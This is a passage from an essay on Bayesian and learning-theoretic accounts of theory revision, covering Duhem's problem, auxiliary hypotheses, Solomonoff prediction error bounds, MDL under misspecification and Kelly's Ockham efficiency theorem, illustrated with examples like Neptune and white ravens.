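Dorling's inputs are guesses about how nineteenth-century astronomers would have bet. He says that his conclusions hold over a wide range of plausible values, but they depend heavily on the 2 per cent figure. A historian who thought the rivals did better could use the same formula to argue that the astronomers were dogmatic. The calculation shows that their reaction could have been reasonable, but not that it was. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, argues that the Bayesian approach does not solve Duhem's problem.

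### A formula for sharing the blame

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler calculation, which Gershman adopts. Write h for the core hypothesis, a for the auxiliary and d for the data. Strevens assumes that the data affect belief in h only by showing that h and a are not both true. Then

$$P(h|d) = \frac{1 - P(a|h)}{1 - P(a|h)\,P(h)}\,P(h)$$

where P(a|h) is the learner's confidence in the auxiliary if the core is true. Gershman points out that belief in the core always falls, that it falls further when the learner was confident in the auxiliary, and that a strong prior for the core reduces the fall.

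The last of these effects disappears if we write the formula in odds:

$$\text{new odds on } h = (1 - P(a|h)) \times \text{old odds on } h$$

The multiplier does not depend on the prior probability of the core. If the learner gives the auxiliary a probability of 1/2 given the core, a failed prediction is one bit of evidence against the core. The same one bit lowers a prior of 90 per cent to 82 per cent and a prior of 50 per cent to 33 per cent. Doubt about the auxiliary, however, weakens the evidence. If the learner were 99 per cent sure of the auxiliary, the same failure would be 6.6 bits of evidence against the core.

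In 2005 the philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that Strevens's assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. Dorling's case supports their objection to some extent. With his probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, Strevens's formula leaves Newton's theory at 78 per cent instead of 89.7. Besides learning that the theory and the auxiliary could not both be true, the astronomers knew how the moon moved, and this counted against most of the rival theories as well.

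The assumption can also be wrong about the direction of the change. Dorling describes an experiment by Einstein and de Haas on the theory that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The result matched the prediction except for a factor of two, and nobody could think of a disturbance that would explain the discrepancy. Physicists still took the experiment as strong support for the theory, because the result would have been extremely improbable without such currents. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two.

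Strevens replied to Fitelson and Waterman that they had misread his central claim. If we learn only that h and a are not both true, his formula follows from the rules of probability. The harder question in any real case is what else we learn from the data.

### When a protective belt is reasonable

Strevens's formula also assumes that the core theory can explain the anomaly once the learner gives up the original auxiliary. Gershman argues that two features of a person's prior make this likely. The prior is sparse, meaning that the person expects a few auxiliary hypotheses to hold nearly all the probability without knowing in advance which ones. The auxiliaries are also deterministic, so each predicts a definite outcome. An anomaly then eliminates the auxiliaries that conflict with it and leaves those that predicted it. To an outsider, the remaining auxiliaries may look like excuses the person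 made up afterwards.

Gershman concludes in an appendix that, with a sufficiently sparse prior, the core theory without its original auxiliary gives the anomaly a probability of 1. This step seems to use the data twice, because it weights the alternative auxiliaries by their probabilities after the anomaly, whereas the likelihood in Bayes' rule requires their probabilities beforehand. If there were ten equally probable alternatives beforehand and only one predicted the anomaly, the core theory without its original auxiliary would have given the anomaly a probability of 1/10 rather than 1.

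That difference can decide whether the theory survives. Suppose a theory has a prior of 0.9, its auxiliary has a probability of 0.6, and its rivals predict the anomaly with certainty. If every alternative auxiliary would have explained the anomaly, the theory's probability falls to 78 per cent. If only one in ten would have, it falls to 26 per cent, because having to pick the right auxiliary after the fact makes the theory's likelihood ten times smaller, a penalty of 3.3 bits. In the moon's case, Newton's theory avoided this kind of penalty because most of its rivals needed the same lucky disturbance.

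Gershman argues that clinging to a belief does not by itself prove irrationality, since a perfectly rational person with suitable priors would do the same. He does not claim to have shown that people reason this way. Testing the account would require measuring people's hypotheses, priors and likelihoods independently, which he notes nobody had yet done systematically.

Some experiments suggest that auxiliary beliefs matter. In one by Gershman and three co-authors, people looked for gold by choosing between two mines. In one condition, they knew that a friendly tycoon sometimes replaced a mine's contents with gold. In another, they knew that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Rocks were therefore stronger evidence about a mine in the tycoon condition, and gold was stronger evidence in the bandit condition. People learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones overall, and this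 tendency was stronger in the bandit condition, as Bayesian reasoning predicts.

Research on stereotypes supports the same conclusion. Gershman cites a 1983 study by Weber and Crocker in which people revised a stereotype more when contrary traits were spread across many members of a group than when they were concentrated in a few. People can easily set aside a few unusual members as a subtype, but contrary traits throughout the group are harder to explain without changing one's view of it.

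The most powerful auxiliary hypotheses are about the source of the evidence. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a source is biased and always reports against a theory, whether or not it is true. If the source is not biased, each report is independently negative 1 per cent of the time if the theory is true, and always negative if it is false. The first negative report is 6.5 bits of evidence against the theory. The second adds 3.3 bits and the third only 0.14, because by then, if the theory is true, the source is probably biased. The total never exceeds 10 bits, however many negative reports arrive.

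This learner follows Bayes' rule at every step, even though from outside it seems to have stopped responding to evidence. Evidence from an independent source would change the learner's beliefs much more. Gershman similarly concludes that changing someone's mind may require changing their auxiliary beliefs first. In his example, two laboratories disagreed in the 1920s about whether certain materials emitted particles under radioactive bombardment. James Chadwick resolved the dispute by showing that one laboratory's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been present.

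### How evidence reaches a general theory

The calculations so far have treated the core theory as one hypothesis and its auxiliaries as others. Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, instead arrange theories in levels. A general theory T at one level generates specific theories $T_i$ at the level below and gives each of them a probability. Observations bear directly only on the specific theories. The likelihood of the general theory is the average of theirs:

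$$P(D|T) = \sum_i P(D|T_i)\,P(T_i|T)$$

A general theory does well under this formula if many of its probable versions fit the data. A single version that fits perfectly may not be enough. A more flexible theory usually has more versions that fit badly, so it receives the same penalty as a permissive hypothesis.

Henderson and colleagues demonstrate this with curves. The lowest level consists of specific curves, and the next consists of polynomials of a given degree, such as straight lines or quadratics. The top level has two theories, one that builds curves from polynomials and one that builds them from sine waves. They gave these two theories equal priors and generated noisy data from a cubic polynomial. With only a few data points, straight lines did better than more complex polynomials, and sine waves did better than polynomials in general. With more points, the polynomial theory did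 better than the sine wave theory.

Either theory can approximate any ordinary curve as closely as one likes, so a determined supporter could have kept either one whatever the data were. The data still favoured the other theory over the sine-wave theory, because much less of the sine-wave theory's prior probability was on curves that fitted them. A theory can therefore lose nearly all of its probability even though its supporters can still make it fit the data.

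Defining a broad claim as a larger set of possibilities makes it safer from refutation, because it then predicts less. Every straight line is also a quadratic whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a quadratic or simpler" can never be less probable than "the curve is a straight line". In an example by Henderson and colleagues, a learner gives 60 per cent to a theory that generates only lines and 40 per cent to one that generates quadratics, a tenth of which happen to be lines. The probability that the curve is a line is 64 per cent, and the probability that it is a quadratic or simpler is 100 per cent. But scientists who prefer the linear theory are comparing the two generating theories, and the simpler of those can be more probable.

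A general theory can also become well established before any specific version of it does. Henderson and colleagues describe a computer model that learned about 16 variables, some diseases and some symptoms. After 20 examples, it had put most of its probability on the general pattern that diseases cause symptoms, although it could not yet tell which disease caused which symptom. Refuting one proposed link then would hardly lower the probability of the general pattern, because many other combinations of links would still fit the data.

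A general theory of this kind also guides the choice of repairs. Suppose the theory says that behaviour can cause symptoms only by way of a disease, and factory work is found to be correlated with chest pain. If no known disease fits the data, the learner may infer a new one and keep the general theory. The prior already allowed for the new disease, but gave it a very low probability. Henderson and colleagues see this as a model of how scientists arrive at theories that nobody had written down before. It works only for new theories that the existing framework can generate, so a theory built from entirely new concepts would still require a change to the prior.

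Some frameworks have no version that accommodates a new finding. The strict form of the central dogma of molecular biology held that genetic information flows from DNA to RNA to proteins and never backwards. No version of it could accommodate reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. After its discovery, biologists replaced the strict form with a scheme that allowed the reverse step in certain cases.

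### What a repair costs

Under a simplicity-weighted prior, evidence can defeat a theory even if its supporters can always change an auxiliary hypothesis, because each change lengthens the description, just as naming the position of a white raven did. A change is worth making only if it raises the log probability of the observations by more bits than are needed to state the change.

A single repair that explains many observations can make a theory more probable, even though it also makes the theory more complex. If the repair takes 20 bits to state and makes each of ten puzzling observations 5 bits more probable, the theory gains 30 bits overall. If each observation instead needs its own 10-bit repair for the same 5-bit gain, the theory ends up 50 bits worse off than if its supporters had left the anomalies unexplained.

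Supporters might try to avoid the loss of prior probability by keeping the repair vague. "Some unseen planet is disturbing Uranus" takes far fewer bits than a statement of the planet's mass and orbit. But most possible planets would not disturb Uranus in the way astronomers observed, so the vague version gives those observations a low probability. This lower likelihood offsets much of the prior probability gained by leaving out the details.

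Gershman makes the same point about "ad hoc" hypotheses, the term scientists use for those devised to save a theory. Bayes' rule has no separate penalty for them. They are hypotheses with a low prior that make the awkward data very probable, and some of them turn out to be true, as the one about Neptune did. Specifying the planet lowered the hypothesis's prior, but it also let Le Verrier and Adams predict where to look. The telescope then provided evidence that an explanation fitted only to past data could not have gained.

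The prior probability of a conspiracy theory can keep falling as its defenders add assumptions to protect it. Gershman notes that Holocaust deniers have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they answer that the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why the immigration statistics disagree, and then why someone would have falsified those statistics. Even if each new assumption had a probability of 1/4 given the earlier ones, ten of them would lower the theory's prior probability by 20 bits, or a factor of about a million.

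However much complexity a repair adds to a theory, the theory remains a serious candidate unless a rival can explain the observations more simply. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, to account for an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and several astronomers reported seeing it. He died in 1877, still convinced that Vulcan existed. Almost forty years later, Einstein's general theory of relativity provided a simpler rival, predicting the drift exactly without an extra planet.

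## How much evidence it takes to displace a simple hypothesis

A white raven refutes the hypothesis that all ravens are black, but most contrary evidence only makes a hypothesis less probable. Suppose a learner starts with the simple hypothesis that a coin is fair, but the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A fair coin could produce any run of flips, so no run can refute the hypothesis. Each flip gives on average 0.029 bits of evidence for the true rate over a fair coin. If the true hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, the learner needs about 690 flips to reach even odds.

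| True rate of heads | Average evidence per flip, in bits | Flips needed to overcome 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 690 |
| 51% | 0.00029 | 69,000 |

A false hypothesis can therefore last a long time if it is close to the truth. But a learner who believes the 51 per cent coin is fair is wrong by only one percentage point on each flip. A theorem Solomonoff published in 1978 quantifies this trade-off between how long an error lasts and how large it is.

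### A limit on total error

Write μ for the true source of the data, which has to be computable, and M for the Solomonoff learner's predictions. At each step t, take the difference between the probabilities that μ and M give to each possible next symbol a, square it, and add up the squares. The theorem limits the sum of these errors over all time, averaged over the sequences that μ might produce:

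$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E} \sum_a \big(\mu(a|x_{<t}) - M(a|x_{<t})\big)^2 \le K(\mu) \ln 2$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols before step t. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, call the proof surprisingly simple. M is a weighted sum over hypotheses, and one of its terms is the true source with its weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The other terms cannot be negative, so for every sequence x

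$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)} \mu(x)$$

Dominance means that the ratio μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds $2^{K(\mu)}$, so its natural logarithm never exceeds K(μ) ln 2. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each symbol. By a standard inequality, the expected value of each term is at least as large as the squared error at that step. The squared errors therefore add up to at most K(μ) ln 2.

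This limit depends only on the complexity of the truth, so the total squared error from believing a false hypothesis cannot exceed it, however simple that hypothesis is. In the coin example, with only two candidates 20 bits apart, the limit is 20 × ln 2, or 13.9. The learner facing the 60 per cent coin makes a squared error of about 0.02 on each of 690 flips, and the learner facing the 51 per cent coin makes one of about 0.0002 on each of 69,000 flips, so both totals come to about 13.9.

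Large errors are therefore rare. In this example, the learner's forecast is off by more than ten percentage points at most about 1,400 times on average, however long the sequence runs. Hutter shows that decisions based on the forecasts are also good. If someone who knew the true source would make 10,000 mistakes on average, this learner would make at most about 11,100.

The theorem does not determine when the errors occur. Suppose the first million ravens are black and all later ones are white. Describing this pattern takes about 29 bits more than describing the law that all ravens are black, by the earlier formula for naming a position. The learner predicts almost perfectly for a million birds and then makes its worst mistake. Poland and Hutter point out that one cannot derive a rate of convergence from the limit, because the errors need not shrink steadily. The earlier result on the extra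 bits needed for an exception provides part of the missing information about timing.

### Keeping only the best hypothesis

Averaging over every hypothesis usually takes too much computation, so many practical learning methods use only one. The minimum description length principle selects the hypothesis that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and then the data with its help. This is also the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Poland and Hutter note that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting is roughly a search for such a hypothesis.

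With two hypotheses, it makes little difference whether the learner averages their predictions or uses only the better hypothesis. In the earlier example of a fair coin against a program 20 bits longer, the Bayesian mixture's probabilities for the correct symbols fall short of 1 by a total of 10.25. A learner that uses only the better hypothesis gives the correct symbol a probability of 50 per cent for about 20 symbols and then switches to the program, so its total shortfall is also about 10.

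With many hypotheses, the difference can be enormous. Poland and Hutter give an example, restated here with ravens. There are 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight. One is that all ravens are black. Under each of the others, the ravens turn white permanently at a different position, from the first bird to the 1,023rd. All the ravens are in fact black.

At each step, only one of the surviving hypotheses predicts that the next raven is white. The mixture therefore gives a white raven a probability of 1/1,024, then 1/1,023, and so on up to 1/2. These probabilities add up to 6.5, just below the limit of 6.9. One version of MDL instead compares only the best hypothesis that predicts a black raven with the best one that predicts a white raven. These two have the same weight, and the other hypotheses that predict black, up to a thousand of them, are ignored. This learner therefore gives a white raven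 a probability of 1/2 for each of 1,023 birds, which adds up to 511.5.

Poland and Hutter prove limits for minimum description length (MDL) learners in general, assuming only that the true source is among the hypotheses. K is the length of the true source's description.

| Learner | Limit on total squared error | Limit when K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | K ln 2 | 14 |
| Finds the best hypothesis for each possible next symbol | $2^K$ + K ln 2 | about 1 million |
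| Picks one hypothesis and predicts with it | 21 × $2^K$ | about 22 million |

*MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) shows that a minimum description length (MDL) learner's total error can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe the true hypothesis, even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. In its example, the true coin is fair, and the false hypotheses give heads a probability of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. With about a million hypotheses, each taking 20 bits to describe, the learner's total error is at least 12,000. The flips usually contain slightly too many or too few heads by chance. When there are too many, some false rate fits the surplus better than 1/2 does, and the learner adopts it. As the surplus shrinks relative to the number of flips, the learner moves to a false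 rate closer to 1/2.

These errors are much less harmful than those in the raven example. After n flips, the expected squared error is at most on the order of K/n, and the huge total accumulates only over an astronomically long time. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice. In the raven example, the error stays large for about $2^K$ steps, which they regard as critical.

The slow learning about coins depends much more on how the false hypotheses are arranged than on the weight of the true one. It persists even if the true hypothesis has twice the weight of each rival. If the simple false rates are not crowded around the true rate, the total error is again of the order of K. So rivals of comparable weight can slow a learner down, as in the conjecture about broad hypotheses, but here they do so only because the learner ignores all but one of its hypotheses.

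### A head start of 40,000 bits

A Bayesian mixture can also be slow to displace a simple hypothesis when its candidate models must learn from the same data. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, dated 2018 but written ten years earlier) compares two models of Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. The simple model predicts each character from the one before it, and the complex model uses the previous two. Both start with uniform priors over their probabilities and update them as the text goes on.

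The complex model has a separate set of probabilities for every pair of characters, so it needs more text to estimate them. For about the first 100,000 characters, the simple model predicts better and gains a lead of about 40,000 bits. The complex model then predicts better, but makes up the lead only around character 310,000. Over those 210,000 characters, the mixture keeps predicting like the simple model, although the complex one gains an average of 0.19 bits per character. Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon.

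The learner is slow to switch to the complex model because the early text had already made the odds in favor of the simple one very high when the contrary evidence began. The prior on the two models has almost nothing to do with the delay. At the average rate of gain, an extra 20-bit penalty on the complex model would postpone the switch by only about 100 characters. The learner also gives every new character its full weight as evidence, so the delay does not come from updating too little on each one.

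If the two models start with equal weights, the mixture still needs at most one bit more to encode the book than the better of the two. But switching from the simple model to the complex one after the first 100,000 characters would have taken about 40,000 fewer bits than using either model alone.

Van Erven and colleagues therefore propose a prior over sequences of models, called the switch distribution. One of its hypotheses might be "use the simple model up to character 100,000 and the complex one from then on". With a prior they suggest, specifying that position takes about 33 bits, much as stating a rule with one exception requires giving the position of the white raven. Those 33 bits, plus a few more to name the models, are far fewer than the 40,000 that switching saves. On the novel, the switch distribution began to predict like the complex model almost as soon as that model became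 the better one. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, it still settles on the true model if the candidates include it.

The Solomonoff learner already includes this remedy. The switch distribution is computable, so it has a program of some length L and a weight of $2^{-L}$. By dominance, the learner's total log loss is at most L bits more than the switch distribution's. The long delay is a problem for learners that consider only a short list of candidates, as all learners in practical use do.

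A Bayesian who really believed the two-model mixture would have to think the catch-up pattern almost impossible. Let p be the learner's probabilities and q any other forecaster's. If p is right, the average value of q(x)/p(x) is at most 1, because multiplying each ratio by p(x) and adding up the results gives the sum of the q(x), which is at most 1. Since the ratio is never negative, the probability that it reaches $2^k$ is at most $2^{-k}$. So the learner must assign a probability of at most $2^{-40{,}000}$ to the switch distribution beating the learner's own predictions by 40,000 bits. Van Erven and colleagues remark that such things happen all the time in practice.

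Some Bayesians replied to them that this is a case of "garbage in, garbage out". Nobody thinks that Wilde drew his characters at random from either model, and a learner with better models or priors would not have the problem. Van Erven and colleagues agree that one should use better models where they exist. But they think that correct priors may be impossible to obtain, and that people have to work with wrong models all the time. Both sides seem right to me to locate the fault in the list of hypotheses and not in Bayes' rule, and

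 the disagreement is about what to do when nobody has a better list.

### When every hypothesis is false

The complex model eventually catches up, but if none of the learner's hypotheses is true (what statisticians call misspecification), the learner can stay wrong no matter how much data it sees. Grünwald and Langford construct such a case in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*.

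The learner has to sort examples into two classes. It has one good classifier, which misclassifies 20 per cent of examples, and an endless list of bad ones, which each misclassify 35 per cent. Every bad classifier is right about the easy examples, which make up 30 per cent, and guesses independently on the hard ones. The learner assumes, as is standard, that a classifier errs equally often on every kind of example, which is false for the bad classifiers.

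After 1,000 examples, the good classifier has made about 200 errors. Describing the correct labels with its help takes 1,000 × H(0.2) = 722 bits, where

$$H(\mu) = -\mu \log_2 \mu - (1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu)$$

A bad classifier has a probability of $2^{-700}$ of guessing all of the roughly 700 hard examples correctly. Because the list is endless, some classifier does so, typically around number $2^{700}$. Suppose the prior falls slowly along the list, so that naming classifier number k takes little more than $\log_2 k$ bits. Naming the lucky classifier then takes about 700 bits and encoding its errors takes none, so its total is about 22 bits lower than the good classifier's. After 10,000 examples, a different lucky classifier wins by about 220 bits. Each winner still errs on 35 per cent of new examples.

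Grünwald and Langford prove that if the best classifier has an error rate of μ, the learner's error rate can remain at any value from μ up to H(μ)/2, where H is the binary entropy in bits. The gap is widest when μ is 20 per cent and the learner's error rate can remain at about 36 per cent. The result holds for MDL and for the full Bayesian mixture. It requires a prior with a slowly falling tail, such as one based on the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier's index k.

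The mixture still meets its guarantee in bits here, since it encodes the labels in about 700 bits, fewer than the good classifier's 722. But because the assumption about errors is false, the learner that needs the fewest bits no longer makes the fewest mistakes. Grünwald and Langford show that a different rule, which minimises an upper limit on the error rate, eventually reaches the best rate in the list.

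In this example the learner gives up a good, simple hypothesis too easily. It abandons the good classifier, which is at the top of the list and takes very few bits to name, for classifiers that take hundreds of bits. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found the same tendency in experiments with linear regression, the fitting of straight-line relationships. Their model assumed that the noise was equally strong everywhere, but in the data its strength varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables.

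Their remedy is to raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, the learning rate, which is usually below 1. In bits, the rule becomes

new log-odds = old log-odds + η × bits of evidence

With η = 1/2, the good classifier's 722 bits of errors would count as only 361, while the lucky classifier would still take 700 bits to name, so the good one would score better. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data using a method they call SafeBayes, which tends to give a low rate when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. They describe its results on their data as quite encouraging.

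A learner with a low η revises its beliefs less than Bayes' rule prescribes, as people did in the urn experiments. This was a mistake in the urn problem, where one of the two hypotheses was certainly true, but it can be an improvement when all of a learner's hypotheses are false. Small revisions therefore do not by themselves show that a learner is reasoning badly.

The Solomonoff learner avoids this trap if the true source is computable, because the source is then one of its hypotheses.

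### How much depends on the universal computer

The limit on total error depends on the choice of universal computer, because complexity does. Defenders of Solomonoff's approach reply that a hypothesis's complexity on two computers differs by at most a constant c, the length of a program that translates between them. Changing the computer therefore adds at most c ln 2 to the limit, however long the sequence is.

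A constant can still be large compared with the evidence anyone will collect. If a change of computer makes the truth 1,000 bits longer relative to a false rival, the learner needs 1,000 more bits of evidence to reach even odds. For the coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, that is about 3.5 million more flips. Sterkenburg adds that it matters whether we choose the computers or the sequence first. If we fix two computers, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows, but if we fix the sequence first, we can find two computers that give it complexities differing by as much as we like.

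Defenders can also argue that learners with different Solomonoff priors will eventually make similar forecasts. Any two of these priors dominate each other, so once normalised they agree about which events have probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the forecasts of priors that agree in this way almost surely converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022) accepts this for the sake of argument in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, but notes that it does not help in the short run. After ten zeros, a learner whose prior is based on an unusual computer may expect ones from now on, and the theorem gives no reason to call that forecast worse than the usual one.

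Neth's main objection is to a second reply, that a real learner can use a computable approximation to the Solomonoff prior. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, such as the one the opponent with the white ravens produces by running the learner's own program. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and the convergence theorem then no longer applies.

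Two people can follow Bayes' rule, see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about the future. For example, Anna treats every digit in a sequence as a fair coin flip, while Ben gives half of his prior to that hypothesis and half to "every digit is 0". They then watch an endless run of zeros. Anna always gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 and remains certain that a 1 will turn up, while Ben soon becomes almost certain that it never will.

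Defenders therefore have to choose between the exact Solomonoff prior, whose forecasts converge but which nobody can use, and approximations, for which the choice of computer may matter forever. They could accept only approximations that assign zero probability to the same events, but these would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. Neth claims only that approximations are not guaranteed to converge, not that they always diverge.

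The choice of computer can also have a permanent effect when the learner's actions determine what it observes. Leike and Hutter constructed "dogmatic priors" for agents that maximise reward. They chose a universal computer that makes one hypothesis simple, and therefore probable: that any departure from a given policy leads to zero reward for ever. As long as the policy brings in some reward, the agent never departs from it, and so never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. The limit on total error does not prevent this, because it applies only to predictions about what the agent actually observes.

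These theorems also bear on the earlier doubt about what a preference for simplicity adds. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) examines the argument that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity and are provably reliable. He replies that this apparent preference is better understood as an assumption that some program can at least approximate the source's probabilities. Every Bayesian mixture is reliable when its assumptions hold, so the proof of reliability does not justify Occam's razor. In his later chapter, Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

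The proof of the error limit supports him. It assumes only that the true source has some positive weight w, and the limit is ln(1/w) for any prior. But the weights cannot add up to more than one, so at most $2^k$ hypotheses can have a weight of $2^{-k}$ or more. Any prior over an infinite list must therefore give almost all hypotheses a high error limit. A simplicity-weighted prior gives the low limits to hypotheses with short programs. A prior that favoured some other set would satisfy the same theorem, and its learner would find the truth quickly when the truth was in that set.

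## What learning theory says about when to retract

The philosopher Kevin Kelly has tried to justify a preference for simple hypotheses without using a prior. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he surveys the usual defences of Occam's razor and finds them wishful, circular or irrelevant. He proposes instead to count retractions, the times a learner withdraws an answer before reaching the truth.

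### Learning in the limit

Kelly's argument comes from formal learning theory, which Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold founded in the 1960s. In the model Gold published in 1967, a learner receives data one item at a time and may change its answer after each. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the true answer, whichever of the possibilities under consideration that is, and it need not know when it has settled. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, calls the wider tradition of judging methods this way convergentism and traces it to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce.

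The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) applies this standard to whether every raven a learner will ever observe is black. A bold learner answers yes until a white raven appears and no from then on, so it ends up right in either case. A sceptic who never goes beyond the data never answers yes, so it fails if all the ravens are black.

A reliable learner must sometimes give up a broad hypothesis that is still consistent with the data. Suppose a learner knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite set of observations contradicts either hypothesis. If the learner starts with the first and waits for a refutation, it could see only black swans for ever and count each one as an exception. If it instead switches whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans so far have the other colour, it will settle on the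 truth.

A theorem explains why the swan question has a solution. A learner can reliably find the true hypothesis exactly when each candidate can be split into finitely or countably many versions, each of which evidence would eventually refute if it were false. "All but finitely many swans are white" splits into versions like "at most three swans are black". The encyclopedia compares this to how scientists add auxiliary hypotheses to a general theory to test it.

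Success in the limit does not constrain what a learner conjectures at any particular time. The learner could hold an elaborate false theory for the first million observations and correct it afterwards. Success also does not require a preference for simplicity. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) proves that whenever a learner can eventually avoid all prediction errors, it can do so by following a fixed order of preference over finite bodies of evidence. That order need not track simplicity or keep the number of retractions low.

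### Kelly's game against nature

Suppose a learner wants to know exactly how many white ravens it will ever see, and knows that the number is finite. Kelly treats this as a game against nature, which chooses the order of the birds and can delay a white one for any length of time.

Suppose two learners are trying to work out how many ravens are white. One always gives the simplest answer that fits the observations, so it starts with "none". The other starts with "exactly two". An opponent who chooses the observations shows the second learner black ravens until it changes its answer to "none". The learner must do this eventually, because otherwise it would stay wrong forever if no white raven appeared. The opponent then shows it a white raven, followed by black ones until it says "exactly one", and then a second white raven, followed by black ones until it says "exactly two".

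| Ravens shown | Learner who starts with "none" | Learner who starts with "exactly two" |
|---|---|---|
| Only black | none | two, then none (1 retraction) |
| One white, then only black | one (1 retraction) | one (2 retractions) |
| Another white, then only black | two (2 retractions) | two (3 retractions) |

The true answer was "exactly two", and the learner who guessed it at the outset still retracted more often.

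Kelly and Mayo-Wilson generalize this in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*. They define an effect as something that may take arbitrarily long to appear but cannot be undone once it does. A white raven and a slight bend in the data that rules out a straight line are both examples. An answer's complexity is the largest number of times the correct answer could change, as new effects appear, on the way from the present data to that answer. "Exactly two" has complexity 2 before any white raven appears and complexity 1 after the first.

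The Ockham efficiency theorem compares learners that converge to the truth and never give an answer the data have refuted, based on how many retractions they might need in the worst case at each level of complexity. A learner does at least as well as every rival at every level if and only if it follows two rules. It gives an answer only if that answer is the single simplest one compatible with the data, and otherwise expresses no opinion. Once it has given an answer, it keeps that answer for as long as it remains the single simplest. The theorem requires that each answer correspond to one set of effects, and that no chain of steps reach a dead end while a longer chain exists.

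The proof generalises the raven game. The opponent can force any learner that converges to go through the answers in order of complexity, so n retractions are unavoidable at level n. A learner that starts with an answer of complexity n must first retract it for a simpler one, which brings the total to n + 1. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that randomising does not improve the learner's worst case, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where a random strategy has a better worst case than any fixed one.

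If a learner has said "exactly two" without seeing a white raven, the opponent can force one extra retraction now or later, and the total is the same. Counting retractions therefore doesn't determine what the learner should do next. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also consider timing, and prefer early retractions to late ones. They argue that even a true belief is not knowledge if true information could still force the learner to give it up. By this standard, the learner should return to the simplest answer at once.

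### Objections, and a white raven nobody sees

A learner that starts with "exactly two" never retracts if it happens to see two white ravens straight away. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson accept this. Their theorem concerns only worst cases, and it compares them separately at each level of complexity because, with no limit on complexity, every learner's overall worst case is infinite. They note that computer scientists similarly compare programs on inputs of the same length.

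Critics have asked why anyone should plan for the worst case. A commenter in the online discussion *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* objected that the rules of the game and the hostile opponent seem designed to favor this version of the razor. Another thought Kolmogorov complexity was a better guide for someone who wants to find the truth quickly, not just eventually. A friend of Kelly's, writing in the notebook entry *Occam's Razor*, is sympathetic to the idea but finds some features of the theorems less than compelling.

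*Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (2022) argues that the theorem gives no reason for confidence in a simple theory's predictions. This seems to me the most serious difficulty. The recommended answer is "none" after one black raven or a million, and the theorem does not give the probability that the next raven will be black. It also allows a learner to withhold an opinion for any finite time.

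Kelly and Konstantin Genin later distinguished between kinds of retraction. Replacing a false answer with a true one is progress, and only replacing a true answer with a false one is a step back. Suppose a learner says "some raven is not black" after seeing only black ones. The opponent can keep showing black ravens until the learner gives up this answer, then show a white one, which proves the answer was true. The bold learner never makes this mistake, because it gives up "all ravens are black" only when that is false.

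This standard demands less than the original. A learner looking at green emeralds could predict a switch to blue tomorrow, then the day after, and so on for a while, before concluding that all emeralds are green. The learner takes no step back, because it only exchanges one false answer for another until it reaches the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the advice that does follow from the weaker standard has more force.

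The discussion so far has assumed that any white raven will eventually be observed. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, drops this assumption and asks about all ravens, including those nobody will ever see. In one possible world every raven is black, and in another a demon always hides a white one from the observer. The data are the same in both worlds, so no learner can converge to the truth in both, and Gold's standard, which requires convergence in every possible world, cannot be met for this question.

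Bayesians face the same problem. As black ravens accumulate, the learner's odds on the law that all ravens are black approach the prior odds of a world with no white raven against a world with one that stays hidden. If the prior gives these two worlds 40 per cent and 10 per cent, belief in the law approaches 80 per cent but never exceeds it, however many black ravens the learner sees. Lin responds by looking for a weaker kind of convergence that learners can achieve but that still favours concluding that all ravens are black. He also uses it to constrain Bayesian priors.

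### Giving up the truth and coming back

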